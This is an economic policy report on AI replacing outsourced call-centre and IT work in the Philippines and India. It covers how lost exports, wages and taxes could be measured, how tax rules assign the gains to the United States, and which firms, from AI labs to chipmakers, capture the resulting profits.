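# Sharing AI gains with countries that lose outsourced service work

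## How AI separates lost service jobs from the profits

Outsourced services are tasks that a company pays another firm to do instead of its own staff, such as answering customers' calls, keeping accounts or maintaining software. The industry is also called business process outsourcing (BPO). When the supplier works from another country, the service is an export of that country.

AI systems can now do some outsourced service work. If an American company uses one to run its support line, workers in Manila or Bengaluru may lose their jobs, while the savings and the AI supplier's income arise in the United States. The unemployed workers and the profits are then under different governments. Proposals to share AI gains aim to send some of the money to the countries that lose work. In this report, "claimant country" means a country that sells outsourced services, loses or may lose some of that work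 to AI, and hosts no frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models).

How much outsourced service work AI has displaced is disputed. Displaced work is work that people would have been paid to do had AI not done it. This includes work that companies would have hired new people for, so displacement can grow even while employment grows. Recent figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) show that the Philippine outsourcing workforce is still growing.

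### The industry in the Philippines and India

The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2020 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* defines the outsourcing industry broadly, including procurement, logistics, production scheduling and order processing as well as help desks and call centres. In practice, the Philippines sells mostly help desk and call centre services. The industry had revenue of $40.3 billion in 2025 and employed 1.89 million people, 1.68 million of them in contact centres and business processing, according to the *Industry Overview* (2026) from IBPAP, the country's outsourcing trade association. North American buyers take 65–70% of the industry's output. Independent suppliers handle most of the work, and the remaining 20–25% goes through "global capability centres", offices that a multinational runs for its own use.

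India's industry is several times larger and leans towards software. The annual review by the trade body Nasscom, *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), estimated technology revenue at $315 billion for fiscal year 2026, including $246 billion from exports. IT services brought in $149 billion and business process work $59 billion. Employment was on course to reach 5.95 million, according to Nasscom figures in Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. *India Tech’s Next Innings* (Gupta, Gandhi and Bahal, 2026) estimated the industry's contribution at nearly 7% of GDP.

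Ghoshal (2012), in *How the Philippiness outplayed India in the outsourcing game*, gave what he called the usual reasons for the Philippine outsourcing boom: a large English-speaking population, about 500,000 graduates entering the job market each year, a cultural affinity with the United States, and wages much lower than in other large English-speaking countries. The Philippines also benefited from following India, which had already made Western companies comfortable with sending work abroad. One person in the Philippine industry told Ghoshal that it "did feed off the success of India". The government also attracted firms by offering tax breaks and other incentives in IT parks and centres, which made up 71% of the 427 economic zones registered with the Philippine zone authority in 2024, according to AMRO, an organisation that monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia.

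Much of this advantage comes from price. A Philippine contact centre takes in about $20,100 a year for each worker, by IBPAP's figures, which has to cover the worker's wage and the centre's premises and profit. An AI supplier has to charge less than roughly that amount for the same work.

### How a contract fee becomes wages, taxes and dollars

Only part of the fee an American client pays goes to workers' wages. In the Philippine Statistics Authority's *2021 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* (2023), outsourcing and IT firms reported revenue of 848.5 billion pesos and paid their employees 373.8 billion, or about 44%. Other expenses were about 42% of revenue, leaving a surplus of about 14%. Average pay was 440,411 pesos a year. These shares are only a rough guide, because the survey counted 849,058 workers, while the industry association counted 1.45 million that year.

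Workers' wages provide household income and tax revenue. Employers deduct income tax from wages, and households pay sales taxes when they spend. Their spending also becomes income for others, such as landlords and food sellers near the office. AMRO found that the sector generates more domestic value added per unit of input than average and strongly supports downstream businesses. The government can also tax the centre's profit, but incentives in the economic zones reduce that revenue. A good deal of the public revenue at stake therefore probably comes from taxes on wages and the spending they fund.

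The fee also brings in foreign currency. The client pays in dollars, and the centre sells dollars to a bank to get the pesos it needs to pay its staff. The bank can then sell the dollars to an importer of fuel or machinery. A country that imports more goods than it exports depends on such inflows. Outsourcing supplied about 64% of Philippine services exports in 2024 and was the second-largest source of foreign exchange after remittances, the money that Filipinos abroad send home. For 2025, the central bank projected outsourcing receipts of $33.5 billion, as reported in the Daily Guardian's *PH BOP deficit to persist amid global trade risks*, and remittances came to $35.6 billion, according to Metrobank, a Philippine bank.

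AMRO put the industry's 2024 revenue at the equivalent of 8.2% of GDP and its workforce at 3.8% of total employment. The revenue figure overstates the industry's share of the economy, because revenue includes what the centres spend on imported equipment and software, while GDP counts only the value added at home.

### An invented contract

In a hypothetical example, a US firm with American customers pays a call centre in Manila $1,000,000 a year. The firm then buys an AI system from another US company to do 60% of the work. It cuts the centre's fee to $400,000, pays the AI supplier $150,000, and saves the remaining $450,000.

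| Where the $1,000,000 goes each year | Before AI | After AI | Reaches the Philippines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manila call centre | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| US AI supplier | $0 | $150,000 | No |
| Saving to the US firm | $0 | $450,000 | No |

The Philippines loses $600,000 of exports. The old fee paid for about 50 jobs, and the lost part for about 30, at the industry's average revenue per contact-centre worker. If wages take 44% of revenue, as in the official survey, about $264,000 of the lost revenue used to go to wages.

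The final gains and losses may be smaller than these sums. The Philippine economy loses less than $600,000 of income if the 30 workers find other jobs or the centre finds another client. The supplier's $150,000 is revenue, and its profit is what remains after it pays for computing and engineers. The US firm initially keeps the $450,000, but competition may force it to pass some of that to customers through lower prices.

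Under the contract, the new payment goes from one US company to another, and no Philippine firm makes or receives it. A withholding tax, which the payer deducts from a payment before sending it abroad, would not help the Philippines here because the payer is in the United States and sends nothing abroad.

The situation would be different if the buyer of the AI were in the Philippines. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models that situation with an accounting firm whose customers are all at home. The firm hands execution of the work to a foreign AI agent, so part of what local customers pay now goes to a supplier abroad. Local work still disappears, but the payment starts inside the country, where the government can see it and tax it, and the model includes such a tax on agent purchases. A claimant country may well face both situations at once, with its exporters losing American contracts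 while its own banks and shops subscribe to American AI. A tax on the subscriptions would raise money, but from a different transaction than the one that replaced the call centre's contract.

### Residence and source

Governments justify taxing income by one of two links, which the United Nations' *Revision of the Manual for Negotiation of Bilateral Tax Treaties* (2011) explains.

One link that lets a country tax income is the taxpayer's residence. A country's residents are the people who live there and the companies it treats as its own because they were incorporated or are managed there. Most countries tax their residents on their worldwide income. Taxing on this basis is called residence taxation, and the residence country is the one where the company earning the income is based for tax.

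The other link is between the country and the income. Under source taxation, a country may tax income that arises on its territory even when a foreigner earns it. In the manual's example, the state where a mine lies can tax the proceeds, whoever owns the mine. The usual justification is that the state helped create the opportunity to earn the money. Wages for work done entirely in one country have their source only in that country. To tax a foreign company, a source country also needs a sufficient connection with it, which tax lawyers call nexus. When both links apply, tax treaties settle which country may tax first.

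According to the manual, income has no geographical location because it is a quantity that accountants calculate by adding and subtracting. Countries assign it a source by convention, based on where the assets and activities that produced it are located. This convention can change, and much of the argument in later sections is about whether it should.

Before the AI system arrived, both links tied the $1,000,000 fee to the Philippines, because the Manila centre was a Philippine company and its staff worked there. Both links now tie the replacement to the United States, assuming the supplier's servers are there. The supplier is a US resident, and so is the firm that saves the $450,000. The Philippines therefore no longer has either ground for taxing the missing $600,000.

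A broader definition of source would not necessarily help. Governments are negotiating a UN protocol on taxing cross-border services, and the United Nations' *Workstream II Co-Leads’ Draft Issues Note* (2025) schedules the text for the General Assembly in the second half of 2027. The Tax Justice Network's *Submission to Workstream II on Cross Border Services fifth session* (2026) describes the draft as a series of tests applied in order. Income arises where the supplier performs the service or, if that test does not apply, where the consumer resides, and failing that, where the payer resides or deducts the cost. In the invented contract, all three tests place the income in the United States. Campaigners for developing countries have good reasons to want taxing rights for the places where customers are, but a country that has lost a contract was home to the seller, so the taxing rights would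 go to the customer's country instead.

### Why domestic policy cannot close the gap

If the call centre had been in Ohio, the 30 workers would claim unemployment insurance, which American employers fund through payroll taxes. The federal government would collect corporate tax on whatever part of the $450,000 remained as profit and on the AI supplier's profit. Congress could spend some of that revenue on the people who lost their jobs, though it might choose not to.

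With the centre in Manila, neither the US nor the Philippine government has both the displaced workers and the profits in its jurisdiction. US unemployment insurance covers people who worked in the United States. A Philippine insurance fund could pay the 30 workers, but its contributions would come from Philippine payrolls, which shrink as claims rise. Levy Yeyati finds a similar problem in his model of local services, where the government pays a universal grant and a supplement for unused working hours. Displacement raises the cost of the supplement, and as national income falls, the grant takes up a larger share of it.

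Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that when the winners and losers from a new technology live in the same country, domestic policy can at least in principle compensate the losers. They reason that many of the winners' gains are windfalls, which a government can tax without much damage to the economy, so everyone could be better off. When the gains and costs fall in different countries, the winners would have to pay across a border. Korinek and Stiglitz note that no system of global governance exists to make such transfers, and they doubt that governments concerned mainly with their own citizens would have the political will even if one did.

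The winners also may not gain enough to fully compensate the losers. In the invented contract, the American side gains at most $600,000 minus the cost of running the AI. That covers the full Philippine loss only if the displaced workers and the centre's spare resources can earn at least as much elsewhere as the AI costs to run. If the 30 people stay idle, the American gain is smaller than the Philippine loss.

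National inequality statistics may hide the problem. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a 2026 paper on how governments could share the income from very advanced AI, considers an economy behind the technological frontier, where part of that income goes to foreigners. Measured inequality among residents can then fall because some of the highest incomes are no longer in the country. But residents as a whole have less to spend, and their government has less to redistribute.

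### Loss, obligation and collection

Debates about AI and outsourcing often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether a loss occurred, whether anybody owes anything for it, and which instrument could collect the money.

The loss in the invented contract is certain because the example assumes it. A real centre that loses 60% of a contract may have lost that work because of AI, a cheaper rival or a client's bad year, and it may have won other work in the meantime. Working out AI's effect requires data on contracts, hiring and exports, and an estimate of what would have happened without AI.

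A proven loss also does not show that anyone owes compensation. If the US firm had moved the same 60% of the work to a centre in India, the Philippines would have lost the same $600,000, and few people would say that India owed it anything. Countries regularly lose export business to competitors. Anyone who thinks losing it to AI is different has to explain why, and say who owes the compensation: the AI supplier, the firm that saved the money, or the US government that taxes them both.

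Whether a country can collect money is a matter of law and power, separate from whether it can prove a loss or has a moral claim to compensation. A digital services tax, which falls on the revenue a company earns from digital services in a country, would bring the Philippines money from the AI subscriptions that Filipinos buy, even if no call centre had closed. But if the Philippines proved its loss and won the moral argument, its tax authority would still have no taxpayer to assess for the missing $600,000.

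## Measuring what an exporting country has lost

A country's loss to AI is the gap between the number of outsourcing jobs it has and the number it would have had without AI. Statisticians can count the existing jobs, but they can only estimate the number without AI, which economists call the counterfactual. Much of the disagreement about displacement is about this estimate.

Call-centre employment is falling worldwide but growing in the Philippines, where many people expected AI to do the most damage. These job counts may well both be right, even though they seem to conflict, but neither measures what a country has lost.

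### The fall in call-centre jobs worldwide

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a decline. Revelio, which estimates employment from online professional profiles, found that global call-centre headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the other 62 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent year-on-year fall was the steepest.

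The decline started in high-income countries, so the countries that buy outsourced services have borne part of the loss. The United States had 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 at the latest count, a fall of 3.7%, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). The consultancy WDGC wrote in the same magazine that the true fall might be closer to 10%.

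Revelio's comparison within middle-income countries is more informative for claimant countries. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, call-centre headcount in these countries tracked headcount in other office and administrative work. Since then, call-centre headcount has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. AI replacing call-centre workers would produce this pattern, but so would clients cutting back after over-hiring support staff during the pandemic.

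Revelio also tracked where call-centre workers go when they change jobs. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So when a call-centre job disappears, the country usually loses some of the wage, but not all of it.

### What profile data can and cannot show

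Many workers have no online profile, so Revelio Labs weights the profiles that do exist, according to its *Methodologies*. For example, if 90% of American engineers have a profile, each profile counts as 1.1 engineers, and if 25% of German nurses have one, each counts as four nurses.

Revelio can calculate these weights in detail only for the United States, where official statistics report employment by detailed occupation. For other countries it multiplies an occupation factor by a country factor, which assumes the two are independent. If American call-centre workers were half as likely as the average American worker to have a profile, Revelio would assume the same ratio in the Philippines. But a call-centre job in Manila often goes to a graduate, who may be much more likely to keep a profile than an American in the same job. If so, Revelio would overcount Filipino agents.

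A constant error of this kind would not affect a country's growth rate, since it would inflate every year's count by the same proportion. It would still distort the global total by giving some countries too much weight. And if call-centre workers lost interest in online profiles over time, Revelio could mistake that for a fall in employment.

The latest readings need the most caution. People are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so Revelio uses a model to predict recent hires and departures. The steepest fall on record is therefore partly a prediction. The run of eight falls is stronger evidence, because people have had time to update their profiles since the earlier ones. Revelio also uses a model to estimate pay, trained on visa applications, job advertisements and workers' self-reports, with a multiplier for each country.

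The Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* lists general problems with private labour data: the people on a platform may not represent all workers, definitions differ, and there are limits to how well the data can be benchmarked against official figures.

### Growth in the Philippines

The Philippine IT-BPM industry's workforce grew from 1.82 million in 2024 to about 1.9 million in 2025, and IBPAP expected it to reach nearly 1.97 million in 2026 (Manila Bulletin, *Philippine IT-BPM forecast to exceed 3% global average growth*, 2026). Contact centres and business processing, the part of the industry that AI seems most likely to hurt, added roughly 60,000 workers. The contact-centre association CXAP took this as a sign that AI was helping (Ayeng, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, 2026).

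Service jobs can increase in the Philippines even while AI reduces their number worldwide. A company that needs fewer agents may cut its expensive American staff first and keep, or even expand, its cheaper contract in Manila. The Philippines would then do a larger share of the remaining work through offshoring.

*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) argues that revenue and employment are diverging. Revenue grew 9.2% and employment 8.2% in 2023. In 2025 they grew 5% and 4.4%, and the forecasts for 2026 are 5.3% and 3.6%. Employment growth has slowed sharply, but the figures only weakly support a widening gap. The difference was 1.0 percentage points in 2023, 0.6 in 2025 and 1.7 in the 2026 forecast. Revenue growth also includes price rises, which need no extra workers.

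Headcounts may also understate the damage. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reported allegations that the American company TTEC had done this to at least 1,500 call-centre employees. Whether such workers appear in the industry's totals depends on how each employer reports them.

Ordinary staff turnover makes job losses even harder to see. About 40% of contact-centre workers leave each year, according to Malaya's *IBPAP to reset targets*. At that rate, a centre could shrink by a tenth in about three months without dismissing anyone, by not replacing those who leave. The loss would fall on applicants who never got an offer. Existing workers are worried too. In November 2026 some were planning a work stoppage, the "National Day to Disconnect", over the threat from AI, according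 to *BPO Workers Threaten National Work Stoppage Over AI Job Displacement Concerns* (Ayeng, 2026).

IBPAP's 2022 roadmap aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026, IBPAP (2026) lowered the target to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, and the low end of that range is below the 2025 level. The association cited rapid AI adoption and stronger global competition, according to BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026).

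The cut of 360,000 jobs, from the old target of 2.5 million to the new best case of 2.14 million, should not be attributed to AI alone. In The Straits Times, the economist J.C. Punongbayan read it as partly a correction of over-ambitious plans. He calculated that the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025, while the new best case requires about 4%, close to what contact centres achieved in 2025. IBPAP had also agreed in advance to review the targets in 2025, and it had cut targets before generative AI was on the market. BusinessWorld's *Outsourcing industry tempers goals* reported that it lowered projected job growth for 2020–2022 from 8% a year to between 3% and 7%.

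### Why unemployment rates are a weak test

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the data show no AI shock in the Philippines or India (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*). He argues that if AI were displacing white-collar work at scale, the effects would appear first in these two countries, because outsourcing accounts for a large share of employment there. Yet from 2021 to July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India.

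Outsourcing provides only 3.8% of Philippine jobs, which implies about 47 million workers in the whole economy. If the industry lost 100,000 jobs, more than 5% of its workforce, and none of those people found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. A four-point fall during the recovery from the pandemic could easily hide that rise.

In practice the effect on unemployment would be smaller, because many people who lose a call-centre job take a lower-paid one, for example in a shop, and still count as employed. A graduate who would have joined a call centre may go abroad or stay in education, and never enter the unemployment figures.

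Slok has a better argument about demand. He points out that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled. He attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce. If AI makes each customer conversation cheaper, companies may want many more of them.

This can happen if the volume of work grows faster than the amount each person does. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan described, AI assistance raised the number of customer issues that support workers resolved per hour by 15%. If the volume of issues stayed the same, employers would need about 13% fewer hours of work. Volume would have to rise by more than 15% to create jobs. But most of the ten years in Slok's series came before ChatGPT, so we cannot infer from the doubling how demand has responded to generative AI. The slower growth since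 2023 is at least as consistent with a modest response as with a large one.

### Exposure and observed loss

Studies of exposure estimate which tasks AI could do. Rogelberg cited an estimate from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that 86% of customer service representatives' tasks have high potential for automation. This estimate does not mean that 86% of the jobs will disappear, or that any have disappeared yet. Employers may adopt the technology slowly, use it to help staff, or find that customers dislike it.

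Exposure still helps identify who would lose. According to an International Labour Organization working paper cited by Revelio, the jobs most open to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but they are disproportionately the entry-level office jobs that have led women and young people into steady work. In the Philippines, contact centres provided 89% of the industry's jobs in 2024, according to AMRO, so the country has much less of the specialised work that might cushion a fall.

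Studies of what has happened report smaller effects. Punongbayan cited a separate ILO review from June 2026, which concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited even as the organisation of work changed. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor*, a World Bank study by Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025), drew on interviews with representatives of 40 digital service exporters in the Philippines and Uzbekistan and with 20 workers. The firms reported some displacement, mainly of junior and lower-skilled workers, and called it modest. Interviews with surviving firms tend to miss the worst cases, and managers have reason to sound confident to clients. The study also noted that in some economies, job postings for digitally delivered services fell when ChatGPT appeared and had not recovered.

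The research firm Gartner (2025) found a similar pattern among buyers of customer service. In October 2025, 20% of 321 customer service leaders said they had reduced the number of agents because of AI. Another 55% said they were serving more customers with stable staffing. The 20% figure probably understates displacement, because some of the companies with stable staffing would presumably have hired more people to serve the extra customers. Gartner instead presented the results as evidence that AI was adding to workers' abilities rather than replacing them. Both the interviews and the survey are more than a year old, which is a long time for this technology.

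Company announcements deserve less weight. Revelio noted that the call-centre operator TP aims to save €150–170 million a year through a programme of AI and cost reduction, and that the head of its competitor TaskUs thinks AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. TP's target includes savings that don't come from AI, and the TaskUs figure is an estimate of possible savings.

### Estimating the jobs that would have existed

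To estimate the loss from these figures, an analyst needs a comparison group of workers whose jobs face similar economic conditions but less pressure from AI. Other office workers in the same country are a reasonable choice, since Revelio found that the two groups followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release.

An imaginary country has 1,000,000 outsourcing workers. Before AI, outsourcing employment grew 7% a year and other office employment 5%. This year other office employment grew only 4%. An analyst assumes that whatever slowed it by one percentage point would have slowed outsourcing equally, and so expects outsourcing to have grown 6%, but it grew 2%.

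The country now has 1,020,000 outsourcing workers, which is 20,000 more than a year earlier but 40,000 fewer than it would have had. If the same thing happens the next year, employment reaches 1,040,400 instead of 1,123,600. The shortfall grows to 83,200, even though the industry association could truthfully announce record employment in both years.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it depends on the comparison group being unaffected by the change under study. That condition isn't quite met here, because AI also does some other office work, which holds down growth in the comparison group and makes the estimated loss too small. But Revelio found that half of the call-centre workers who move take other customer service, sales or office jobs. Some of them therefore join the comparison group and raise its employment, which makes the estimated loss too large. An analyst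 could check the size of this second effect by trying comparison groups that few former call-centre workers enter.

The result can depend on the growth rate expected. With expected growth of 4% instead of 6%, the shortfall is 20,000 jobs, and with 2% there is none. At the 9.6% that the Philippines' old target required, the shortfall would be 76,000. Since a government seeking compensation has reason to prefer the target and one asked to pay has reason to prefer last year's growth, it would help if both agreed on the comparison group before seeing the results.

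### Separating AI from other causes

The shortfall of 40,000 reflects everything that hurt outsourcing but not other office work, and AI is only one possible cause. For instance, Sharma (2026) reports in *QA* that Jamaica's outsourcing industry wants to win back 10,000 jobs, but we can't tell from that number alone whether those jobs went to machines or to another country.

The most direct way to check whether AI replaced the workers is to find out who does the work now. If a client's calls still reach human agents in India or Texas, the work has moved. If the client handles as many customers as before with fewer human agents anywhere, AI is a more likely explanation. This check requires records that clients and contractors usually keep private.

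Without such records, a case like TTEC's is hard to judge. Ammachchi reported that former employees alleged they lost their jobs because Verizon, an American telecoms company, had ended its contract. Verizon might have been buying AI, looking for a cheaper supplier, or bringing work back to the United States before regulators forced it to. The last is a serious possibility, because American politicians and regulators have made several proposals against offshoring.

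The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would apply to employers with at least 50 full-time call-centre workers, or their equivalent in hours. An employer moving 30% or more of a centre's work abroad would have to notify the Labor Department 120 days ahead or risk a fine of up to $10,000 a day. The department would put the employer on a public list for up to five years, and the employer would be ineligible for federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years. An employer that already had a grant would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money it had received, or almost the whole grant over a year.

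Those penalties are for new moves abroad, so an existing contract in Manila would not trigger them, but the bill's disclosure rules would affect existing contracts. With some exceptions, agents abroad would have to state their location at the start of a call and offer a transfer to someone in the United States. Companies using AI for customer service would have to disclose that and offer a transfer to a human in the United States. The bill would thus discourage both offshoring and automation.

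Senators Gallego and Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 on 29 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The bill's tracking page on wtfvote.us showed no further action as of June 2026. The U.S. Congress record shows a matching House bill from 12 August 2025, which another tracker, PolicyRisk, still listed only as introduced in September 2026.

Senator Moreno's bill, the *Halting International Relocation of Employment Act* (2025), or HIRE Act, would directly raise the price of buying services from abroad. It would put a 25% tax on payments to foreigners for services that benefit consumers in the United States, and would stop companies from deducting either the payment or the tax from their taxable income. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, a deductible $100 fee costs a profitable company $79 after tax. Under the bill it would cost $125,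 or 58% more. The revenue would go into a fund for training and employment programmes in the United States. Moreno introduced the bill on 6 October 2025, and it went to the Finance Committee. The tax would have applied to payments made after the end of 2025.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, has proposed its own rules in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026). They would cap the share of customer service calls that companies handle abroad, and the FCC asks whether 30% would be a suitable limit. They would also give customers the right to be transferred to the United States and require foreign agents to be proficient in American English. The rules would cover telephone, cable and satellite television companies and their affiliates. Comments closed in June 2026, and the rules were still a proposal when Punongbayan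 wrote in November.

The Philippines could lose jobs because of these measures even if none takes effect. Punongbayan thought the prospect of restrictions could lead clients to postpone expansion there, and that researchers should study this effect separately from automation. Because the FCC's proposed rules are narrow in scope, an analyst could compare Philippine employment on telecoms accounts with employment on accounts for banks and retailers that use AI to a similar extent. If telecoms work falls faster after March 2026, the proposed rules are a plausible cause of the difference. The FCC also asked companies what percentage of their calls they handle at home and abroad, and detailed answers would help show where the work has gone.

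Sometimes the loss of a job can't be divided cleanly between AI and another cause, such as a tax. Suppose a Manila centre charges $100 for a piece of work, an American AI supplier charges $110, and an American call centre charges $300. The client uses the Manila centre until a 25% tax on its fee raises the cost to $125, then switches to AI. The job would have stayed in Manila without the tax. It would also have stayed without AI, because the American call centre would still have been far more expensive. Any percentage split between the two causes would be a convention that negotiators would have to agree on.

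### From jobs to exports, wages and taxes

Suppose comparisons like these attribute 15,000 of the imaginary country's 40,000 missing jobs to American policy and foreign competitors, leaving 25,000 attributed to AI. The table converts those 25,000 jobs into a full year of lost revenue, wages and taxes, using Philippine figures of $20,100 in revenue per contact-centre worker and wages at 44% of revenue. The 15% for taxes on wages and on the spending they support is an assumption. The last column repeats the calculation with lower expected growth.

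| | Expected growth of 6% | Expected growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing jobs | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Jobs lost to other causes | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Jobs lost to AI | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| Lost exports | $503 million | $101 million |
| Wages within those exports | $221 million | $44 million |
| Taxes on those wages and the spending they support | $33 million | $7 million |

The three amounts overlap, so a claimant should not add them together. They are also gross losses. If the 25,000 people earn 60% as much in other jobs, the net wage loss is $88 million instead of $221 million, and the tax loss shrinks similarly. Exports may not recover along with wages. Someone who moves from a call centre to a local restaurant earns pesos from Filipino customers and brings in no dollars. A finance ministry worried about paying for imports would therefore care more about the exports figure, minus what the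 centres spent on foreign software and equipment.

Average figures may overstate the loss if AI mainly replaces beginners. The table implies a wage of about $740 a month, while Rogelberg gave a range of roughly $243 to $1,948 for Filipino call-centre workers. If all 25,000 missing jobs paid the lowest wage, lost wages would be $73 million a year. For Indian software, the table's figures would understate the loss. Nasscom's totals imply that India's technology industry exports about $41,000 per worker, so each job lost there would reduce exports by about twice as much as the table implies.

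The expected growth rate is still the weakest number in the table. Lowering it by two percentage points reduces the estimated loss to AI by four-fifths, because the estimated number of jobs lost to other causes stays the same. If governments use such estimates to divide money between countries, they will need to publish a range and state the growth rate assumed at each end.

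## Tracing where the gains end up

A claimant country that has estimated its loss still has to find out who gained. In the invented contract, the Philippines loses $600,000 of exports a year, and the AI supplier charges $150,000 for the same work. At a 20% margin, the supplier makes a profit of $30,000, a twentieth of the lost exports. Most of the gain is the $450,000 that the client firm saves.

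### The recipients in the invented contract

The supplier spends the remaining $120,000 of its fee on computing, staff and other costs. The client's saving and the supplier's profit total $480,000, but much of that ends up with other people. Suppose the client passes half of its saving to its customers through lower prices, and both companies pay 21% federal corporate tax on the profit they keep. The second column of the table repeats the calculation for a supplier that charges $500,000 for the same work and has the same costs.

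| Who gains each year | Supplier charges $150,000 | Supplier charges $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Client's customers | $225,000 | $50,000 |
| Client's shareholders | $177,750 | $39,500 |
| AI supplier's shareholders | $23,700 | $300,200 |
| US treasury | $53,550 | $90,300 |
| Total | $480,000 | $480,000 |

The Philippines loses $600,000 at either price, but the supplier's profit before tax is $30,000 at the lower price and $380,000 at the higher one. A 10% levy on AI suppliers' profits would therefore raise $3,000 or $38,000. At the lower price, even a levy that took the whole profit would replace only about 11% of the $264,000 in wages that the lost work used to pay. A pledge by frontier labs to share their profits would fall short in the same way.

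The US treasury collects more when the supplier charges more, because corporate tax doesn't apply to the part of the gain that customers receive as lower prices. The client's saving is also hard for any government to single out, because the client's accounts show lower costs and perhaps a higher profit, and many things besides AI could have caused either.

### What decides the price

The supplier can't charge more than $600,000 while the client could go back to Manila, and it won't charge less than its cost of $120,000 for long. Levy Yeyati models the price as a bargain between these limits. The supplier gets its cost plus a share of the difference, and the share measures its bargaining power. In the invented contract the difference is $480,000, so a price of $150,000 implies a share of about 6%, and a price of $500,000 implies about 79%.

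The share can change over time. In an extension of the model, local people lose the skills to do the work, which makes it more expensive to return to human labour and lets the AI supplier charge more when the contract is renewed. Similarly, once the Manila centre has let its trained staff go, it may no longer be able to take the work back for $600,000, and the supplier may raise its low initial price.

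But competition between AI suppliers lowers prices, which shifts the gains to their clients. Anthropic, a leading frontier lab, estimated in its share prospectus that price reductions and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Open-weight models add to the pressure because anyone can download and run them without paying a lab. If competition drove the price in the invented contract down to $120,000, the client would save the whole $480,000 and a levy on the supplier's profit would raise nothing.

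### Who is making the profits now

Neither of the two largest American labs made an operating profit in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan noted that about $2 billion of its costs were non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, so the 20% in the invented contract is a little high. OpenAI told investors that its revenue had risen by nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

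Much of the labs' revenue goes to the companies that supply their computing. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元同比增长1127% 调整后营业利润24.63亿美元* (2026). It pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to computing clusters until May 2029, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

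OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, according to leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified and capefearadvisors cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from its customers. As an investor in OpenAI, Microsoft would also share in any later profit.

The chipmaker NVIDIA earns far more than any lab. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, nearly three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter. Its hyperscale segment, which covers the largest cloud companies, brought in $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

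With these proportions, the $120,000 of costs in the invented contract includes a good deal of profit for other companies. If the supplier, like Anthropic, spends 58% of its revenue on computing, $87,000 of its $150,000 fee goes to computing. If half of that buys NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA earns about $29,000 at its operating margin of 67%, almost as much as the AI supplier. The half is a guess, and some labs rely heavily on chips that Google and Amazon design, but the chipmaker's profit would be substantial with any plausible figure.

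A 1% levy on operating profit would have raised nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI in the third quarter and $775 million from NVIDIA. A 1% levy on revenue would have raised about $270 million from the two labs. A levy on labs' profits could still become valuable, since the labs are spending heavily now in the hope of large profits later. Korinek and Stiglitz think that AI tends to create natural monopolies, and a lab with few rivals could charge closer to the $500,000 in the table. Until then, chip companies earn much of the rent (profit above what a firm needs to stay in business), and clients and their customers get much of the saving.

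### Where the profit from foreign customers goes

In the invented contract, the client and the supplier are both American, so the supplier would normally report its profit in the United States. But a Manila bank that subscribes to an American AI model may sign its contract with the American parent company or with a subsidiary in a third country, such as Ireland, where many American technology companies have based their foreign sales. The subsidiary pays the parent for the right to sell the model, and the higher that fee is, the more of the profit ends up in the United States instead of Ireland.

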